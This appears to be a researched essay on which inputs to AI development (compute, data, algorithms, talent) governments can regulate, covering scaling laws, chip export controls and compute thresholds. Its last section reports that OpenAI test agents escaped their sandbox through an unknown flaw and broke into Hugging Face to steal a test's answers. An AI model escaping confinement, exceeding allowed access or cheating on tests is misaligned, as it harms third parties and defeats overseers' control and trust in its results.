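# Compute, Data, Algorithms and Talent Compared as Targets of AI Governance

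## The inputs to AI development and the framework of compute, data and algorithms

Companies build modern artificial intelligence (AI) models out of computing power, data, algorithms, the work of skilled people, and money. A government that wants to monitor, slow or stop this development can act on any of these inputs. It could license chip sales, restrict a dataset, treat a research result as a secret, limit whom a laboratory may hire, or block an investment. It could instead regulate the finished model. Most proposals since about 2020 have chosen computing power, usually called "compute", which covers both the processing needed to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. How good a choice that was depends largely on what each input does during development.

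### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To make one, a developer first prepares data by gathering text, filtering it and cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this work in more detail than most, since the institute published its training data and code along with the models. The institute combined web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning the institute's own software pipelines generated them.

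Pretraining comes next and takes most of the compute. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, this gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Because pretraining takes so much compute, the institute made the key decisions in advance. For example, it set learning rates using a rule fitted across model sizes. Its largest model has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A "mid-training" stage then used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and extended the length of text the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens.

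Post-training improves the model at particular kinds of work. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a setting such as a code sandbox or a search engine, an automatic checker scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The institute trained five specialist models this way, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also starts from separate specialists in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but combines them by distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce their outputs.

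At deployment, the developer tunes the model for speed, checks it for safety, and either sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Running the model also uses compute, and uses more now that developers train models to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek redesigned part of V4's architecture to reduce the compute that long reasoning needs.

Data determine what a model can learn about. Algorithms, which include the model's architecture and training recipe, determine how much it learns from each token and each operation. Compute limits the size of the model and the amount of text it can process. A developer who is short of one input can often partly compensate with another. The K2 team trained two models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One was a dense network, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token. The other was a "mixture of experts",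 which routes each token through a small part of the network and activates about a seventh as many parameters. The second model matched the first or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. Better data can have a similar effect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token but performs on a par, before post-training, with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data.

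### The compute rule of thumb and scaling laws

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication on a chip. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them per token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly

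6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its provider. But the Act counts cumulative training compute, and this figure excludes post-training, so the rule alone is not enough to determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

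Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to compute. By the same rule, pretraining the 375-billion-parameter K2 flagship took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while pretraining the dense 32-billion-parameter model took about 4.3 × 10²⁴. The dense model required about twice as much compute because it uses all of its parameters on every token and was trained on more tokens.

An outsider who doesn't know a model's parameter count or number of training tokens can estimate its training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both approaches. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example of each from the Commission's guidelines. In the first, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5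 × 10²² FLOP, as the rule predicts. The second starts from 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. The hardware method requires no knowledge of the training recipe, and a cloud provider could supply most of the numbers.

Compute attracted policymakers' attention mainly because of scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. As a developer adds parameters, data and compute together, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law:

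error ≈ a × (compute)⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiments. Multiplying compute by ten then always cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, each tenfold increase would cut it by about 11 per cent. Progress of this kind is steady and expensive, and a developer can forecast it from small runs before paying for a large one.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the development of research on scaling laws. Researchers at Baidu described power-law behaviour in model size and training data, and OpenAI extended it to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with compute as a third variable. The later "Chinchilla" results concerned how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a larger model must train on less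 text, and some split between the two gives the lowest error. Developers plan this way in practice. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model that the South Korean government funded as part of a "sovereign AI" programme. The model's developers had about four months and a fixed budget of FLOP, and they chose its size and token count based on those limits.

Scaling laws describe only the average prediction error for a given training recipe and kind of data, and a better recipe shifts the whole curve. They do not predict the scale at which a model will become able to write a working exploit. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, as more of the gains come from synthetic data and from reasoning when the model is used.

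### The AI triad

In 2020 CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, published Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan summarised the field for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three components the AI triad. Computer scientists already knew this division, and Buchanan applied it to policy.

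His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year, which had 175 billion parameters. Elsewhere he put its training compute at 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. That is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A student's summary of Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, which mixes the paper's points with later events, ties the choice of policy tools to which element matters most. If algorithms matter most, the scarce resource is the people who can design them, and the state can use tools such as visas to attract and keep them. If data matter most, it can curate and release datasets that it alone holds, such as medical records and satellite imagery, and address their biases. If compute matters most, it can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and pay for computing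 that academic researchers could not otherwise afford.

In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued that strategists had neglected compute. He complained that people kept comparing data to oil while treating compute as a dull commodity. China, with a large bureaucracy collecting data and capable technology firms, did well on data and algorithms but depended on other countries for compute. The amount of compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The United States and two friendly countries, Japan and the Netherlands, held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China imported 84 per cent of its chips. Buchanan therefore proposed export controls, but he warned that cutting off chips might in the long run help China build its own industry by removing foreign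 competitors. He thought limits on chipmaking equipment were more promising.

Buchanan took this argument into government when he joined the Biden White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and related technology to China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, in late 2025, he said events had confirmed that compute was central and that he would have gone further and faster, though he was judging a policy he had helped design. The same conversation contains some evidence against the execution of the policy, if not the idea. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed to a chart showing that sales of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began, and Buchanan had rated controls on that equipment as the best lever in 2020. Buchanan also conceded that he would have chosen a different technical parameter for the first chip rules.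 He added that a lead in compute "buys us time" but achieves nothing if the country does not use that time to put AI to work in its own agencies.

A government can use the triad as an inventory for national strategy, noting where it is strong in each element and where it depends on a rival or an ally, then matching a tool to each gap. The Aspen Institute (2024) recommended this to the United States Congress as a way to plan public spending on AI, beginning with a national store of well-prepared data. For most countries, the inventory shows more dependence than leverage. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* puts the American and Chinese share of the world's AI data-centre capacity at more than 90 per cent, and concludes that most states will never be able to sustain the infrastructure that the most capable models need on their own.

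### What the triad leaves out

The triad does not list talent separately, although all three inputs depend on it. Engineers design the algorithms, build the data pipelines and keep thousands of chips working together. Buchanan's framework includes talent under algorithms, while other frameworks count it separately. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), also from CSET, lists four things a state needs to adopt AI: data, scientists and engineers, compute, and organisations that have adapted to the technology. It stresses the last, arguing that armed forces have often owned a new technology but failed to reorganise around it. The triad also omits money, which pays for chips, data licences and salaries, and which governments can screen or trace.

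The larger gap is that the triad describes what goes into a model but leaves out the trained model itself, which is what people use, steal or misuse. A trained model is also an input for the next developer. The coding model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) began as Kimi K2.5, a finished model from another company. The Composer team continued its pretraining on data dominated by code and then applied reinforcement learning. Counting only this team's compute would miss everything that went into training Kimi K2.5. Synthetic data also blur the distinction between compute and data, since a developer can use spare compute to generate training text.

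Some later writers have adapted the triad to account for this. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) considers what a government should regulate if dangerous systems stop needing large data centres. It keeps three categories but changes their contents. Algorithms now include the weights of dangerous models, and compute means decentralised facilities that let people work anonymously. It replaces data with "dangerous inputs", the information someone needs to elicit harmful abilities from a model or get past its safeguards.

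### Whether compute was ever as decisive as it looked

Gupta and Reddie go further. They accept that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research, but argue that officials in Washington wrongly inferred that it also measures how dangerous a system is. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, cited the risk of biological and cyber weapons, yet identified the models to watch by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two also think this inference made policy fragile. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chip exports in January 2025 and announced its withdrawal within four months, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's high-end H200 chips to selected Chinese customers. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could lift the rules without showing that this was safe, because nobody had defined the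 harm the rules were meant to prevent.

Gupta and Reddie's evidence varies in strength. Ukrainian forces use targeting models with only millions of parameters, on small processors about fourteen times less powerful than an H200. This is a good reason not to expect compute rules to stop AI weapons in general, but it has little bearing on rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which no one trains on such hardware. They also point to Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used chips that complied with the export rules. This evidence is more relevant, because the rules were aimed at general-purpose models of this kind. But the models' success could be due either to efficient algorithms or to rules that still allowed the export of very good chips, and Buchanan's regret about the first technical parameter lends some support to the second explanation. DeepSeek itself estimated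 in 2026 that V4-Pro trailed the leading models in reasoning by three to six months, a short delay.

### Control and information

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two questions. The first is whether a government can control who gets an input and how much they get, and the second is what the government learns by observing it. Buchanan's 2020 argument was about control, because chips are physical objects and a few allied countries make them. Erben and colleagues' case for compute thresholds is mostly about information. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, outsiders can check the figure without seeing the code, and the figure correlates closely with cost and roughly with capability. Gupta and Reddie's objection applies mainly to the argument about information, and would hold even if export controls worked perfectly.

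How well a government can control an input often differs from how much it can learn by observing it. A government may have no acceptable way to stop engineers from changing jobs, but it may still learn from a burst of hiring that a company has begun something large. A state that controls the supply of chips can block a sale, but counting the chips in a building shows only how much training could happen there, not what the owner is training. Analysts who score inputs use narrower measures, such as how easily outsiders can detect an input and how well they can measure it.

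## Scoring the inputs, and why proposals settled on compute

A government's choice of which input to target starts with its purpose. It may want to know who is building advanced AI and how far they have got. It may want to deny the technology to a rival while its own companies carry on, or to slow all developers, including its own. Or it may already have a rule, such as a safety standard for large models, and need a way to catch and stop developers who break it.

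To monitor AI development, a government needs an input that large projects cannot easily hide, whether or not it can take that input away. To deny development to a rival, it needs an input the rival can neither make nor buy elsewhere. Slowing everyone is harder, because developers who run short of one input will look for ways around the shortage. To enforce a rule, the government must be able to detect violations and cut off violators.

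*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard argument for choosing compute, groups these purposes into visibility, allocation (who gets AI capabilities, and how fast) and enforcement. It also explains why a government would regulate inputs at all, when most product regulation deals with sale and use. A finished model runs on far less hardware than it took to train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. A regulator that waited for deployment would have to find those small clusters wherever they were, including those run by thieves and hostile states.

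### Four properties of an input

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
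| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They defend the ratings for compute at length and the others more briefly.

Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice that someone holds or uses an input. Large AI clusters rate high because of their bulk. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the largest data centres cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a grid connection. Data and algorithms rate low, presumably because a dataset is a file and a training method is some code or an idea in someone's head. A trained model is also a file, and Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Talent rates medium because researchers publish and change jobs in public. Barnett thinks so few of them can advance the frontier that a government would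 struggle to recruit the best into a secret project unnoticed.

Excludability is how reliably a government or an owner can keep someone from having or using an input. Chips are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else, because each chip performs a limited number of operations per second. Whoever holds a chip can also disconnect other users. Information is not rivalrous, and once people have downloaded a paper or a dataset, removing the original from its website achieves little. Algorithms therefore rate low, and Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Data and trained models rate medium, probably because an owner can keep them private until someone steals or publishes them. For example, a company can sell access to a model without handing over the weights. Talent also rates medium,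 because states can exclude people by refusing visas, but civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go.

Quantifiability is how well anyone can measure the amount of an input. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Tokens of data are also countable, though the count gives little idea of their quality. Researchers can express an algorithmic advance as the compute it saves, but Barnett's collected estimates of the yearly saving range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so the "medium" rating for algorithms looks generous. Talent rates low because measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields. Trained models also rate low, probably because there is no agreed scale of capability.

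Supply-chain concentration is how few suppliers an input depends on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints their finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors. Data come from almost everywhere. Talent and algorithms fall in between, because a modest number of laboratories do much frontier work but universities also train people and publish research. Trained frontier models rate high because only tens of organisations develop them.

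If high counts as three points, medium as two and low as one, compute scores the maximum of 12, talent and trained models score 7 each, and data and algorithms score 6 each. On these four properties, compute comes first whether the goal is to monitor AI development or to deny it to a rival, but the next-best target depends on the goal. Monitoring depends mostly on detectability and quantifiability, where compute scores 6, data, algorithms and talent score 3 each, and trained models score 2. For denying a rival, excludability and concentration matter more, and trained models come second with 5 points to compute's 6, ahead of talent with 4.

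### How policy converged on compute

The paper appeared in February 2024, after the United States had made its main decisions. Buchanan says he became convinced about compute between 2018 and 2020. In his ChinaTalk interview, he calls OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws probably the strongest technical signal, because it expressed mathematically an intuition that a few people already had. GPT-3 followed that May and showed that large investments in compute worked. That summer, Buchanan used these results in a *Foreign Affairs* article to make an argument about leverage over China.

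The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the chip controls to two institutions. One was CSET, then under Jason Matheny, where Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports urging tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and where Chris McGuire led research. Its 750-page report in 2021 recommended export controls. By the end of that year, all five people had joined the Biden administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a similar finding by WIRED, which traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

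The United States also had a legal tool that worked. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. Gupta and Reddie think much of compute's appeal comes from how well it fits the way agencies already administer export controls. Agencies write these controls as numerical limits and enforce them by licensing shipments. They can do both for chips, but they cannot easily put a number on what someone intends to do with an AI model.

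Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, while talks with Japan and the Netherlands were still moving slowly. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. The controls came out on 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The purpose of the controls was less clear than their target. Biden asked for narrow controls, using metaphors such as a scalpel, but told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, spoke of both a "small yard, high fence" and keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Buchanan says the official justification was based on uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking and did not depend on AI becoming very powerful. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose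 department ran the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Scoring the controls requires choosing which of these purposes to judge them against.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used compute to give the government visibility into AI development. Developers had to report training runs above a compute threshold, and owners had to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still showed that this kind of reporting is administratively workable.

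Sastry and colleagues then supplied the general theory, and Ansari now treats detectability, excludability and quantifiability as the standard rationale for targeting compute. Legislators still concentrate on compute. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four American bills on access to chips and computing, including a Chip Security Act and a Remote Access Security Act. Several of the Sastry paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would affect. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this point "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper.

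### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgments, and most of them depend on scale. A cluster of 20,000 chips is highly detectable, but a few dozen chips in an office basement are harder to detect. Barnett considers chips already sold much harder to track than new production. A visible data centre could also be hosting work unrelated to AI.

The ratings also assume that a government has jurisdiction over the input. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Even the United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to help cut China off from chipmaking equipment. Both agreed in January 2023 but adopted narrower rules than Washington wanted.

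Today's market concentration can change. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The export rules were meant to hold China's chipmakers at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines and used older equipment to print each complex pattern in several simpler exposures. But SMIC's success hasn't ended the concentration that matters most for AI. CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* still describes TSMC's chips as the basis of virtually every frontier model. Barnett, writing in August 2026, calls the supply chain "extremely concentrated" and adds that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. However, export controls may help China build its own industry, as Buchanan warned in 2020.

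A high rating means that a government could control an input, but a particular rule may still fail. The 2022 controls cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so Nvidia designed two modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, which it sold until the Commerce Department banned them a year later. Chips were as excludable as the theory predicted, but officials had set the cutoff in the wrong place. Buchanan says the best counterargument, which he never heard, was that the government could not enforce the controls because the bureau that polices them is chronically short of money. He rejects it, arguing that the government could build the capacity. That answers the objection in principle, but it is of little help to someone judging a proposal that the existing bureau would have to enforce.

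### Four more criteria

Sastry and colleagues leave most of the remaining considerations out of their table and discuss them as limitations of compute governance. These considerations should be part of the scoring, because they can reverse its result.

**How closely the input tracks danger.** Training compute is a rough guide to the capability of general-purpose models, but it can be a bad guide for specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, outperformed humans at its task after training with under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Changes after training can matter just as much. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules should take training data into account because small models can be strong in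 risky niches. The argument is persuasive for narrow dangers of this kind, where data could outrank compute despite its lower scores in the table.

**How easily another input replaces it.** A developer without the best chips can use more of the weaker ones or improve its algorithms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale diminish, so developers with little compute may come close to the frontier. In that case, limits on total compute would not keep advanced capabilities scarce, and the paper suggests data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as other targets. Algorithmic research also needs chips for its experiments, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight compute caps would slow it dramatically, and recommends combining caps with other measures such as legal restrictions. This is a strong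 argument against relying on compute limits alone to slow all developers.

**How long control lasts.** Suppose a given capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the same capability will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. At 60-fold a year, it will take about 2.8 × 10²². The compute needed falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at the slower rate and in about 20 months at the faster one. That range is too wide to plan a treaty on, but even at the slower rate, a fixed compute limit would allow more capable systems each year.

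How much the erosion matters again depends on the government's goal. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about relative capability, and efficiency gains help the leader too. Sastry and colleagues expect a few compute-rich developers to build the most capable models for as long as scaling keeps improving them. The leader's advantage does not help a government that wants nobody to cross a fixed line of danger. Barnett, who is concerned with this second case, judges that a government could recover from subverted chip monitoring, would find it difficult to recover from losing track of hardware, and could almost never reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model.

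Governance mechanisms built into chips could extend control, but slowly. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. Chipmaking may become less concentrated during those 5.5 to 8 years.

**Burden on liberty and lawful use.** Compute has an advantage over people and information here because rules on it can be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all chips unaffected. The burden grows as rules become broader. Monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets, and central control over compute gives officials and favoured companies power they could abuse. Heim and colleagues concede that "some things are better ungoverned." Gupta and Reddie add that large firms can afford compliance,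 while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot.

Export controls have tended to cover more goods over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods grew, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. Supplying compute is also expensive for governments. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, accepts that a physical resource is easier to control than data but notes that a national research cloud would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

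### Scoring one proposal

The cluster-reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 is simple enough to score in full. It required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and was housed in a single data centre. The government wanted to know who could train the largest models.

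Sastry and colleagues put an H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 such chips to reach the rule's limit. By their power figures, a cluster that size would draw roughly 130 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed worldwide in 2023.

| Criterion | Evidence | Score for visibility |
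|---|---|---|
| Detectability | A site drawing 130 megawatts is hard to hide | Good |
| Excludability | The rule excludes nobody | Not needed |
| Quantifiability | Owners can add up the speed of their chips, but the government has no independent technical check | Fair |
| Supply-chain concentration | A few chip sellers and cloud companies could confirm the reports | Good |
| Tracks danger | Shows who could train large general models, but not what they train | Fair |
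| Resists substitution | Owners can use a smaller cluster for longer, or split one between sites | Poor |
| Lasts | Efficiency gains shrink the cluster needed for a given capability | Poor |
| Cost in liberty and lawful use | Affects only very large companies, though spies would want the list of sites | Good |

Compute scores poorly on substitution partly because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. Chips in training achieve perhaps 30 per cent of their peak speed, the figure Sastry and colleagues assume. At that rate, a cluster at the reporting limit performs 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A cluster half the size, which its owner need not report, takes about 11 weeks. The order partly closed this gap by also requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. But a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 37 days on a cluster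 a tenth of the size of one at the limit, and neither rule would cover it.

The rule would have given the government a good list of the companies able to train the largest models, if they reported honestly. It would not have found covert projects, whose owners would be unlikely to register them, and it could not have denied chips to a rival. Cutting the reporting threshold tenfold would bring in clusters of about 10,000 H100s, along with more lawful users. The smallest newly covered sites would draw only about 13 megawatts, so an unreported one would be much easier to miss.

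## What compute controls achieve and what compute figures reveal

American chip controls are the longest-running test of using compute to deny AI to a rival. They have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips but not far behind. Compute is also used as a source of information, but it looked less useful for this after December 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year took less training compute than the threshold in California's AI safety law.

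### The record of the chip controls

The United States has repeatedly moved the cutoff for chip sales to China. After the Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The department stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and President Trump allowed them again that summer. In December he approved sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing performance. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials would review each licence application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a supplier could ship to China at most half the volume it sold to American customers. The rules have changed so often that there is no single policy whose effect anyone could measure.

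Smugglers have supplied the Chinese market too. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s running together at 30 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks. But smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for one large run. The estimate also spans more than a factor of ten, so it is a poor basis for judging how well the controls work.

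A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, usually legally, because export licences cover shipments and logging in to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't involve one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train models on rented Nvidia servers. The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills American Action Forum lists, was written to bring this kind of use under licensing.

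Chinese laboratories are short of high-end chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on those chips, never money. But by the company's own estimate, V4-Pro was only three to six months behind in reasoning. With unlimited chips, Chinese laboratories might have caught up entirely, or they might have wasted some of the chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the lag is at best a loose guide to what the controls achieved.

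### The thresholds and what they trigger

Unlike an export control, a compute threshold determines which models or companies must meet a legal duty. It therefore works only as well as compute tracks whatever the law is meant to address.

| Rule | Training compute | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
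| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers have similar duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report its training plans, its security for the model weights and its safety test results to the federal government |
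| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10²³ | The same reports |

California's compute threshold is more rigid than the European Union's. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is part of the statutory definition of a frontier model, so the legislature has to enact any change, though the state's technology department can recommend a new definition each year.

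The American order set a separate biological threshold to try to cover small, specialised models. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the usual dilemma that a broad definition burdens fairly benign models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. If a capable model falls below the law's threshold, the state also loses some of the evidence it would need to notice that the threshold is in the wrong place.

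### Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, two Anthropic co-founders published facts about training that laboratories normally keep secret. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less. The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion that began the next day.

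Both men attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosures, reports a forecast by Kaplan that is more troubling for regulators than the 2026 figures. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

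Anthropic backed SB 53 with its 10²⁶ threshold, which McCandlish described as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He conceded that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures. A company with shares to sell benefits from claiming to be efficient, but the main claim is easier to believe because the disclosure also gave rivals useful information and supported a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

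"Most" leaves room for exceptions, possibly including the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of frontier training runs, pointed out in the discussion on backslashN's page that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. His working figure for Fable 5 was about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an informed guess because Anthropic did not publish totals for individual models. If that is roughly right, the California threshold still covers the very top of Anthropic's range but misses strong models just below it.

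### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But lawyers who examined the incident found that the main gap was elsewhere in the law.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reconstruct the incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI's researchers were testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. They had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously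 unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without anyone having told them to.

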